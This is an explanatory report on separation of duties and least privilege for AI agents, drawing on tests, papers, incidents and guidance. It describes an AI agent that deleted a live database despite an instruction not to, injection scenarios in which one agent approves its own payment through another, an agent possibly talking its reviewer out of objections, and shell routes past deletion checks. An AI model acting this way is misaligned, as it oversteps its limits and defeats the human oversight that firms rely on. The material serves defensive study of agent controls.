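Telling an agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous is simpler than separating proposal, approval and execution, but it stopped few of the disguised attacks in Jing's test. Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. Going by the majority of each model's five answers, they let through 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the disguised attacks respectively. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

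A request for approval also counts as permission in these rates. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of its decisions across all the cases, and the instruction required it to ask in the dangerous ones. The result is therefore good evidence that an instruction to ask for approval is no use if nobody independent answers the request, but weaker evidence that the models failed to recognize danger. The comparison with the gate's 7.7% is also rough, because the models judged a smaller sample.

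### Missing log entries

The auditor can review only what is in the log. When the system handled one action at a time, the log was complete. When several processes wrote to it at once, some entries disappeared:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The append-only log that Clark and Wilson require doesn't help when an entry never reaches it. Jing stopped entries from being lost by making the processes take turns, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

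This was one of four faults found only by running the tests, not by reviewing the design. Another was a programming error that made the system refuse every request of two kinds. This made the system look safer because the test counted the refusals as caution.

### Separations in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running agents that create other agents and write their own tools. The system follows the rule that no party may both prepare an action and authorize it. An agent may grant permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself. L3M refuses any request to create an agent with more permissions than its creator has.

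L3M also makes running a newly built program a separate permission from building it. Suppose the firm wants a new program for matching invoices. The firm could divide the work as follows:

1. A builder agent writes and compiles the program but has no permission to run it.
2. The agent that created the builder passes the finished file to a runner agent and identifies it by its digest.
3. The runner can run that file but not change it, and can write only to a new output folder.

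A prompt injection that takes over the builder can produce a harmful program, but the program does nothing until someone hands it to the runner. An injection that takes over the runner can't alter the program. The handover is the weak point, because the digest proves that the runner has the file its parent chose but not that anyone has checked what the file does. Compiling can itself run code, so the builder also needs a sandbox.

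L3M supports this division but doesn't require it. An agent can also write small tools and use them itself, as long as they need no permission the agent lacks. For these tools, L3M relies on least privilege instead of separation.

Another arrangement limits how much private information separated agents can leak. One agent can read the firm's private files but has no network access, and a researcher agent can search the web but can't read the files. The first agent sends the researcher questions of a fixed length, which limits the private information each question can carry. A 200-byte question can leak at most 1,600 bits, however many websites the researcher visits. This holds even if an attacker controls both agents, as long as they have no other way to communicate, such as the timing of their messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

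The evidence for L3M differs in kind from Jing's. Eisenach and colleagues proved theorems about individual checks, including the ban on granting permissions to oneself, but not about the security of the whole system. In experiments, they measured how much work agents could complete and the cost of review, but did not test how well the system withstood attacks.

In one of those experiments, Claude Opus 5 worked on 37 programming tasks while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same developer, reviewed its risky commands. The reviewer judged about two thirds of the commands safe at first. When it objected, the agent could withdraw the command, defend it or choose another method. The reviewer gave a verdict of "safe" in about nine in ten of the second rounds.

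The agent may have given a good reason to a reviewer that had been too cautious, or it may have talked the reviewer out of a sound objection. As with approval fatigue, telling these apart would require a test that included some commands known to be harmful. L3M uses the agent's own model as the reviewer unless the user has set up a smaller one. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an additional defence and rely on permissions for the firm limits.

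### When two agents count as two parties

Suppose a firm has two agents check each payment, and each agent misses one bad payment in ten, so *p* = 0.1. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both miss a given bad payment is *p*² = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for one agent alone.

If the mistakes are correlated, we have to add their covariance, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would suggest. For two checkers with the same error rate it equals *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both miss is therefore

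*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Correlation *ρ* | Bad payments that both miss | Share of one agent's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second agent catches only about a third of what the first one misses. It also adds false alarms. If each agent wrongly refuses 5% of good payments and either can block a payment, together they refuse 9.75% of good payments when their mistakes are unrelated and 6.9% when the correlation is 0.6.

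#### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying two of the best models from different suppliers may therefore provide less independence than it appears to.

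That 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the *ρ* in the formula depends on whether they are wrong about the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *ρ* directly for nine models from seven developers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

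Kohli also calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel of nine. For *k* judges the formula is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't explain the shared errors.

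These correlations may not hold for invoices. Kohli's questions were ones on which people often disagree, and the models got about a third of them wrong. But the range is useful to a firm choosing a pair of models. If each model missed 10% of bad payments, the least correlated pair would both miss 2.4% of them and the most correlated pair would both miss 6.4%. The firm could measure how often candidate models miss the same invoices by giving them all the same set of known bad ones.

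*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These majority-vote results may not carry over to separation of duties, which usually lets any one approver block a payment. A single objection is then enough to stop the payment, whether or not the objection is correct.

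A deliberate attack may produce a higher correlation than ordinary questions, because the attacker can keep trying until one text deceives both agents. Jing's figures give some idea of how often both could fail. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of the 59 disguised attacks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56. Even if the two models never refused the same attack, at least 50 of the 59 (85%) got past both. These figures again count requests for approval as permission.

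People can share mistakes too, as Citibank's three approvers did when they all misunderstood the same field. Giving agents different information may help more than giving them different models. One agent could read the supplier's invoice while the other sees only the order and the warehouse count. A line hidden in the invoice then can't reach the second agent directly, and the second agent won't repeat a mistake in reading the invoice. An ordinary program that compares the quantities would have different weaknesses from either agent.

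### Approving one's own request through another agent

Two agents with very different models still don't amount to two parties if one can tell the other what to do. Jing cites a 2026 analysis by Kovrr, which argues that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose the payment software requires one agent to propose a payment and a different one to approve it:

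1. An invoice with an injected instruction leads the payment agent to propose sending $12,000 to the wrong account.
2. The payment agent sends the approval agent a message saying that the invoice has been checked and that it should approve the payment.
3. The approval agent treats messages from other agents as instructions, and approves.
4. The software finds two different logins and releases the money.

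The payment agent never had permission to approve anything, but it had authority over an agent that did. Nash and Poland's rule, which forbids one person to carry out two steps on the same invoice, wouldn't stop this because the history records a different name for each step. The theft could succeed even if neither agent intended it.

The same thing can happen if an agent creates its own approver. L3M's ban on granting oneself permissions doesn't by itself prevent this. An agent that may both propose and approve payments, though never the same payment, could create a child agent, pass on its permission to approve, and write the child's instructions. The child's approval would then satisfy a rule that only checks that the proposer and approver have different names.

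L3M records which agent created which, so a payment gate could refuse approval from any agent that the requester had created, directly or through others. But a coordinator could still tell one agent to propose a payment and another to approve it, in which case the coordinator alone makes the decision. The firm therefore has to find out who can change the approver's instructions or permissions and who supplies its evidence. If the requester can do any of these things, or if another agent controls both the requester and the approver, the approval adds little protection.

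Limiting messages between agents helps. By default, L3M lets an agent write only to the agents above and below it in the tree, so two children of the same parent can't write to each other without permission. For payments, the firm could let the requester send only an order number and an amount, and the approver would then fetch the order and the receiving report itself. The requester could still give a false amount, but it couldn't add a reason for the approver to ignore the mismatch.

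Jing's gate avoids the problem because no agent can give it instructions, but it can apply only the rules someone has written. If the buyer types 2,000 filters instead of 200, the gate will catch the mistake only if it has a rule about quantities. An approving agent might notice that the firm has never bought more than 200, but it might also accept another agent's explanation of why the firm suddenly needs 2,000.

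## How authority is distributed in deployed agent systems

A firm that installs a ready-made agent may never write its own policy gate. Instead, it picks a mode from a menu, such as "Ask for approval", "Plan" or "Full Access", and has to guess from the name what the agent will be able to do alone. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that several of these names were poor guides to what the modes allowed. They studied three agents that write software and run commands: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode.

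### Measuring authority by outcome

Chen and colleagues started from a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, reading a file of passwords or releasing a new version of a program. Each outcome is defined by its result, whatever tool or command produces it. For each one, they looked for groups of principals that could produce it but would fail if any member were removed. If a payment needs both an agent and a treasurer, those two form a group, and adding a storekeeper who does nothing doesn't create another.

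They then calculated three figures:

- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can produce at all.
- Authority Separation is the number of principals who must act together, averaged over the outcomes the system can produce.
- Principal Authority is a score for each principal. It earns 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score is the average over the whole list.

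Suppose a firm's list has only three outcomes, and the treasurer can do nothing in the system except approve payments:

| Outcome | Smallest group | Agent's score | Treasurer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Agent | 1 | 0 |
| Pay a supplier | Agent and treasurer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | 0 | 0 |

System Authority is 2/3, and Authority Separation is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The agent's Principal Authority is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5, and the treasurer's is about 0.17. If the firm lets the agent pay suppliers alone, Authority Separation falls to 1, the agent's Principal Authority rises to about 0.67, and the treasurer's falls to zero. System Authority stays at 2/3.

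Some of these products can keep starting new agents, so nobody could examine every possible group. Chen and colleagues put agents with the same permissions into one class. They proved that if members of a class have the same opportunities, examining at most *k* + 1 situations for each outcome gives the exact scores, where *k* is the number of classes. With two classes and 599 outcomes, that is at most 1,797 situations, however many agents the system starts.

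### What the modes allow

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, a sandbox confines the agent's work to certain folders, and the user decides whether it may go further. The agent can produce 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. The other two are impossible. The agent's Principal Authority is therefore

(318 + 279/2)/599 = 457.5/599 ≈ 0.764.

The user's score is (279/2)/599, or about 0.233.

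Turning on "Full Access" mainly removes the user from 279 decisions, which raises the share of outcomes that the agent can produce alone from 53% to 100%. It makes only two new outcomes possible, changing a password and activating a group membership, even though a user might turn it on because she wants the agent to do more.

OpenCode has a "Build" mode for doing the work and a "Plan" mode for planning it. In "Plan", the main agent can't make ordinary changes with the built-in file editor, but it can still change files through shell commands. It can also delegate to helper agents that have the same shell. Chen and colleagues found that both modes can produce the same 537 outcomes, and that a single agent is enough for each one.

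Gemini CLI also has a "Plan" mode, which removes the shell and reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. The two products' planning modes share a name but provide very different protection. The number of tools is also a poor measure of an agent's authority, since one shell can reach files, databases, networks and most other programs on the machine.

Gemini CLI can also have a second language model, called Conseca, review what the agent does. The full results for the 13 configurations are as follows, with identical ones on the same row:

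| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Impossible | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex "Ask for approval" and "Approve for me" | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex "Full Access" | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode "Build" and "Plan" | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini "Default" | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini "Default" with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
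| Gemini "Auto-edit" | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 |
| Gemini "Auto-edit" with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 |
| Gemini "Yolo" | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini "Yolo" with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini "Plan" | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |
| Gemini "Plan" with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 |

Most firms would be wrong to conclude from the averages in the last column that "Yolo" with model review (1.99) is safer than "Default" (1.86). "Default" requires a person's approval for 473 outcomes, while "Yolo" with model review requires it for only seven. For the other 534 outcomes that need two principals, its second principal is a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

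Codex's "Approve for me" mode raises a similar problem. It has the same row as "Ask for approval", but a model called the Guardian gives the approvals. The Guardian can also produce 134 outcomes on its own. Of these, 104 only read data, but 27 change something, such as the state of a shell or terminal, even though Codex runs the Guardian under a profile configured as read-only. The Guardian's Principal Authority is (279/2 + 134)/599, or about 0.457, nearly twice that of the human user it replaces. An attacker who deceives the Guardian may therefore gain use of its ability to act, as well as its approval.

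### Duplicated and divided authority

Adding an agent to a system can duplicate authority or divide it. Suppose a firm has an agent that can pay suppliers alone. Adding a second agent with the same power duplicates the authority. If the second agent must instead approve payments before the first can make them, the firm has divided the authority and created a separation of duties.

Chen and colleagues found a good deal of duplicated authority. Codex's main agent can start other agents that receive its permissions. In "Ask for approval" mode, each new agent scores 0.764, and the main agent's score stays at 0.764. The scores measure what each principal can do, so they don't have to add up to 1. In OpenCode, all four kinds of helper agent can produce the same 537 outcomes as the main agent, including Explore, which is supposed to look through a program's code.

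Gemini CLI's helpers vary more in their authority. The Generalist can do whatever the main agent can do in every mode that has a shell. The Investigator can only read, and scores 0.115 when there is no model review. A third helper, which answers questions about the product, can't produce any outcome on the list. The last two show that a developer can give a helper less authority than the main agent.

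Duplicating authority matters because each agent that holds it gives an attacker another chance. Suppose an injected instruction has an independent 1% chance of taking over each agent. If five agents can each pay suppliers alone, the chance that at least one is taken over is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If a payment needs two agents, the chance that both are taken over is 0.01², or 0.01%. However, if an instruction that takes over one agent always takes over the others, both figures become 1%.

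### Blocking a command without blocking the result

According to Chen and colleagues, a control can reduce authority only by removing every route to an outcome or by raising the minimum number of principals required across all routes to it. Blocking one command does neither if another command has the same effect. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to outcomes.

Codex recognizes a command for forced deletion and sends it for review or refuses it. But the agent can start a shell, which Codex permits, and type the same command there, where Codex doesn't check it. Tests of this covered eight outcomes that involve forced deletion, five inside the project folder and three outside it. Inside the folder, the agent can delete the files without a reviewer. Outside it, the agent still needs approval because the sandbox confines the shell too.

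OpenCode also requires approval for some work outside the project folder, but an agent can avoid the approval step by writing the command differently. The deletion then goes through because OpenCode has no sandbox around the shell. Codex had similar gaps in its command check, but a second limit contained part of the damage. In Jing's test of separated roles, the sandbox also stopped most of the attacks that got past the gate.

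Chen and colleagues reported these routes to both developers in September 2026, and don't claim that either has confirmed them.

### What is possible and what is frequent

AuthorityLens measures what a system can do, not how often it does it. An agent that could delete the customer database on its own counts as holding that authority, even if it never would. This is the right measure for a firm worried about prompt injection, because an attacker looks for the rare case in which the agent would do it. It is less useful for predicting ordinary accidents.

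The figures also weight all 599 outcomes equally, so reading one private file counts as much as deploying faulty software. A firm could instead weight the outcomes by the harm they might do. It should also look at individual outcomes, because a high average can hide a single dangerous one that needs no approval.

An unnoticed route could only make another outcome possible or reduce the number of principals an outcome requires. Chen and colleagues therefore describe System Authority as a lower bound and the number of principals each outcome requires as an upper bound. The results apply to particular versions of the three products from August 2026 and could change with an update.

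The most serious limitation for separation of duties is how the method counts reviewers. Chen and colleagues supplied each approval as an input, so they didn't test whether a reviewer would notice anything wrong. A reviewer counts as one principal whether it reads the request carefully or approves everything. It still counts if it runs on the same model as the requester, or if the requester can tell it what to approve.

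### Least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, concentrates on that kind of influence. Least privilege limits what each agent can access. Parisel's "least autonomy" also considers what an agent's permissions amount to once they combine with those of the agents it can influence. Miller's distinction between permission and authority raised the same problem, and Parisel offers a way to screen for it before a firm turns its agents on:

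1. The firm draws its resources as a tree, with departments as branches and individual files or systems as leaves.
2. It calculates a distance between any two resources. If *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, the distance is 2^−(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitive material. Resources in different divisions are far apart, and those in the same office are close together.
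3. It notes which agents can influence each other. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as running both ways, because a reply can carry an injected instruction.
4. It keeps a link only if the two agents' relevant actions are at least a chosen distance *θ* apart.
5. It adds to each agent's own actions those of every agent it can reach through the remaining links.

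A system satisfies least autonomy if the combined scope of each agent's actions stays within a set limit, someone has authorized every link between agents, and no linked agents hold a forbidden combination of powers. For example, an agent must not be able to influence the decision on its own request.

Parisel illustrates this with an imaginary company. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1, so the distance between them is 2⁻³ = 0.125. The sensitivity factor of 1.75 raises this to 0.21875, which Parisel also chooses as *θ*. One agent writes a market-risk report in Finance and puts evidence in a review queue. A second agent, which can also read Engineering's deployment policy, reads the evidence and decides whether to release something the first agent has asked for. Each agent stays well under the single-agent limit of 0.5. But the first can shape the evidence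 for a decision that benefits it, and the method flags the pair.

The method would miss the same fault if both agents worked only in Finance. Finance is at depth 2, so two resources there can be at most 2 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.0625 apart. This is below *θ*, so the method drops the link. This is a serious weakness at the threshold in Parisel's example, because a payment agent and an approval agent will often work in the same department. The firm could lower *θ*, but then it would have more links to review, many of them harmless.

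Parisel also acknowledges that the distance doesn't depend on what an agent does to a resource. Reading the ledger and deleting it are zero distance apart because both actions involve the same file. The model also leaves out time, so it can't represent an approval that expires on Friday.

Least autonomy is a theory for designing systems, and Parisel reports no experiment. Parisel constructed the example's ten agents to show the different possible results, so we don't know how many of the method's warnings in a real company would point to real dangers, or how many dangers it would miss. The method could still usefully supplement AuthorityLens. A firm could first use AuthorityLens to find payments that appear to need two principals, then draw Parisel's links, without a distance threshold, to see whether one principal can influence the other.

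### A deleted database and an interrupted service

An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when an agent is able to produce a destructive outcome alone. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that provides tools for writing and running software. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin later restored the data.

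The agent could have developed the application using a copy of the data, so its permission to delete the live database was too broad. Lemkin thought a deletion required two principals, the agent and himself as approver. The agent could delete the database alone because his instruction was only text given to the model, and no software outside the model enforced it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation removes the agent's permission to delete live data, which is more reliable than giving it a firmer instruction.

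In the second case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It also said the interruption affected only a service that customers use to track their costs, in one region of mainland China.

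The two accounts disagree about how much blame the agent deserves, but their claims about the permissions are compatible. Amazon said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro could use them. The newspaper reported that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which supports that report. A human engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, though she might have hesitated first.

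In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that people had assumed to be isolated were in contact with one another.

### What six cyber security agencies recommend

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. Its main advice is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access.

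Much of the rest applies least privilege to agents. Each agent should be a separate principal with its own cryptographic identity, so that agents can't share a login. Credentials should expire when the job is finished, and the system should check permissions at every request. To illustrate the last point, the agencies describe a hypothetical customer-service agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling tool can then reach the functions for managing customers' accounts.

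Another invented case resembles the filter purchase. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name. This is both a confused deputy problem and a failure of separation, since nobody independent checks the payments.

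The agencies recommend separation of duties by name. They suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. The number of approvals depends on what is at stake:

| Stakes | Recommended approval |
|---|---|
| Moderate | Several agents |
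| High | Several agents and a person |

Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of such actions. Under this advice, Replit's agent would have needed a person's approval to delete records from the live database.

The weak point in the agencies' recommendations is the approval by several agents for moderate stakes. The agencies don't explain how different the agents must be, or how to tell whether one can influence another, so three copies of one model that all read the same invoice could qualify.

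Following the recommendation for high stakes also requires enough staff. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reported that US officials disagreed about this at a conference in October. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He preferred to restrict the agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. He also said he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges. When agents are given their users' privileges, a tool can end up with an engineer's access to live systems.

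Both positions are reasonable, but for different actions. If an agent reads 400 invoices a day, a person can't usefully approve each reading, and narrow permissions will do more good. If it pays four suppliers a day, the treasurer has time to compare each payment with the order and the receiving report.

### NIST's unfinished standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both rules in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for processes that act on their behalf. An AI agent is such a process, so the control covers it as written. Control AC-5 requires an organization to identify which duties of individuals need separating, and to set access permissions that support the separation. It is less clear how AC-5 applies to agents, because two agents with separate logins aren't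 two individuals, even if they might satisfy an auditor who counts accounts.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In late October 2026 both were still proposals, and the only outline on the project's page, from January 2026, was for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order had directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

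A separate project deals with how an organization identifies its agents and authorizes what they do. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), proposes linking each agent to the person it acts for and recording which data influenced its actions. The project would produce a practical guide based on working examples built in a laboratory. Its first phase would cover agents inside an organization and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

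NIST's paper consists largely of questions. NIST asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, published half a century earlier, has the same difficulty with any open-ended job. NIST also asks how an agent could prove that it has the authority to perform an action, and how to connect an agent's identity with that of the human who approves its requests.

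NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. In a post based on those comments, NIST wrote that identity systems have had many of the problems for decades. That fits the Kiro case, where Amazon blamed access controls that would have been a problem with any tool.

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST responsible for the project, had published a summary of the comments by November 2026. Its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invited comments, and the center had not yet published a draft project description.

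Booth and colleagues ask about least privilege but not directly about separation of duties. Their question about linking agents to human approvers covers part of the subject, but they do not ask whether one agent can serve as an independent check on another. Until NIST publishes its overlay for multi-agent systems, an organization that follows AC-5 will have to decide for itself when two agents count as separate.

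## How separation of duties differs from political separation of powers

Separation of duties and political separation of powers both stop one party from doing everything, but they protect different people from different threats. In a firm, a manager or administrator decides when two agents count as separate, gives them their permissions and can change those permissions at any time. Separation of duties doesn't limit what that person can do. Constitutions divide authority partly to restrain whoever is at the top, and some researchers now want to divide authority among AI agents in the same way.

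### The political doctrine

Separation of powers is the constitutional division of lawmaking, executive and judicial power among independent institutions. *The Rise and Fall of the Separation of Powers* (Calabresi, Berghausen and Albertson, 2012) traces the American version to the British ideal of a mixed regime, in which King, Lords and Commons represented ranks of society, rather than kinds of work, and checked one another.

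The French philosopher Montesquieu divided power by function in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He held that there is no liberty where the same person or body both makes and executes the laws, or where a judge also has either power. James Madison took up this argument in Federalist 47, one of the essays published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. He called the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if those who held them were elected.

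In Federalist 51, Madison discussed how a constitution could keep the branches of government apart. A government has to control both the people it governs and itself. Elections were the main safeguard, but he wanted others. He proposed giving each branch the means to resist the others and its members a personal motive to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who wants to keep his powers will veto a bill that takes them away, regardless of his views on liberty.

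Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguishes three principles that people often run together:

- **Separation of powers**, in his strict sense, keeps lawmaking, judging and executing apart because they are different kinds of work.
- **Division of power** keeps any one person or body from having too much power of any kind.
- **Checks and balances** let one body block another's action, or require its agreement.

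An agency that both writes rules and judges violations breaks the strict separation of powers. It still serves the division of power and checks and balances, because creating it takes some power away from the other branches and it may be able to check them.

Each principle has a rough counterpart in the filter purchase. Least privilege resembles the division of power because both limit the damage one corrupt or mistaken person can do. Requiring a second approval is a check. Strict separation of powers is closest to Clark and Wilson's rule that the person who certifies a payment program may not run it.

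Waldron thinks Montesquieu and Madison mostly asserted that liberty requires the strict separation, without explaining why. He finds a better argument in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, which is that having to live under their own laws restrains legislators only if somebody else enforces those laws. Suppose a legislature considers a heavy tax on private wells. Members who own wells have a reason to keep the tax low, because they will have to pay it. But if they also decide whom to prosecute for not paying, they can pass the heavy tax and choose not to prosecute themselves.

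Separate enforcement isn't always enough. Legislators can pass a law that burdens a group none of them belongs to. Officials may also spare allies from their own party, much as colluding employees can defeat a separation of duties.

### A statute and a payment

Waldron adds an argument of his own, that the state should go through several distinct stages before it uses its power on anyone. For example, a law against dumping waste in rivers might lead to a fine as follows:

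1. The legislature debates and passes a general ban, with fines of up to $12,000. It doesn't name anybody.
2. The government publishes the law. Firms have time to change what they do with their waste, and the environment agency plans its inspections.
3. An inspector finds waste below a factory, and the agency prosecutes the owner.
4. A court hears both sides and decides whether the ban covers what the owner did.
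5. If the owner loses, officials collect the fine.

The filter purchase also goes through stages, from the order to the release of the money. But the buyer, storekeeper, clerk and treasurer all deal with the same 200 filters, whereas the legislature isn't supposed to consider this factory owner at all. If the legislature, the agency and the court each only had to agree to fine her, Waldron would call that a set of checks, but he wants each to do its own kind of work. The US Constitution accordingly forbids legislatures from passing bills of attainder, which punish particular people without a trial. A firm has no similar reason to avoid rules about individuals, and its treasurer may demand extra documents from a single supplier.

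The stages also give the factory owner several chances to respond. She can lobby against the bill, change her methods before the inspections start and defend herself in court. Accountants didn't design the three-way match to give suppliers a hearing. A supplier whose invoice fails the match can complain or sue, but it doesn't take part in the match.

The political division is also static. M. J. C. Vile's "pure doctrine", which Waldron quotes, forbids anyone to belong to two branches at once. Under separation of duties, a purchasing officer may enter one invoice and verify a different one, but under Vile's definition a legislator couldn't serve as a judge, even in cases about laws she had voted against.

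### Point by point

| | Supplier payment | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the roles | Managers, who can change them at any time | A constitution, which is usually harder to change than an ordinary law |
| Whom the division protects | The firm, from its staff and suppliers | Citizens, from their government |
| What it divides | One purchase | Kinds of power, in every case |
| Who settles disagreements | A manager above both employees | Courts, negotiation or the next election |
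| Whether office-holders need rival interests | No, though it helps if they don't share the gains | Yes, on Madison's account |
| Whether it binds the party at the top | No | It is meant to |

The last difference matters most. Suppose a firm's owner wants to pay her brother $12,000 for filters that never arrived. She can tell the administrator to switch off the requirement for a receiving report, make the payment and switch the requirement back on. The software will have followed its rules throughout. Thomas Hobbes, who opposed dividing sovereignty, similarly argued that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never bound by it.

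If she owns the whole firm, she is mostly giving away her own money, but if she has partners or lenders, they need a rule that she can't switch off. Constitutions provide this through entrenchment, which requires a more demanding procedure to change the rule than to change an ordinary one.

A division of duties can help the owner even if it doesn't bind her. Waldron thinks it matters whether a ruler who holds all the powers exercises them in separate stages. He compares this to the Diplock courts in Northern Ireland, which tried some criminal cases without a jury. The judge gave himself directions on the law and made findings of fact before he passed sentence. Similarly, an AI agent that drafts a payment and then reviews its own draft may catch a wrong digit, but it probably won't catch an injected instruction it has already accepted.

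The two arrangements also handle deadlock differently. If the invoice clerk refuses an invoice and the buyer insists on it, the finance director can settle the matter quickly. If a president vetoes a bill and the legislature can't override the veto, the bill fails. Citizens may welcome that if the bill would have taken away their rights, but a firm gains little from leaving an honest supplier unpaid. The drawback of the quick decision is that the finance director has authority over both sides.

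### When separating powers helps voters

Madison relied on rivalry between the branches. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) explains more precisely when that rivalry protects voters. The paper treats a constitution as an incomplete contract. Because a constitution can't specify every decision in advance, politicians have room to abuse their power, and the threat of losing an election isn't enough to stop them. Separating the executive from the legislature helps voters if the two bodies have conflicting interests and must agree on policy, because each then disciplines the other.

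A simpler example than their model shows why both conditions matter. Suppose any office with its own budget can divert $10 million a year to its friends before voters notice:

| Arrangement | Amount diverted |
|---|---|
| A single ruler | $10 million |
| A president and a legislature with separate budgets | $20 million |
| Each needs the other's approval and loses from the other's diversion | $0 |
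| Each needs the other's approval, but they trade approvals | $20 million |

With separate budgets, voters are worse off than under a single ruler. In an earlier paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996) warn that separation can harm voters if it creates a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same money and none bears the full cost. In the terms used above for agents, separate budgets duplicate authority instead of dividing it as joint approval does. The 1996 paper also notes that countries where parliament chooses the government have to design their appointment rules carefully to prevent collusion.

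Requiring both officials to agree didn't protect the public in Schickora's bribery experiment either, where both profited from the same bribe. But a storekeeper doesn't need to be the buyer's rival, because his count gives the firm independent information. Persson and colleagues found that, under suitable checks and balances, separation of powers can also give voters information they wouldn't otherwise have.

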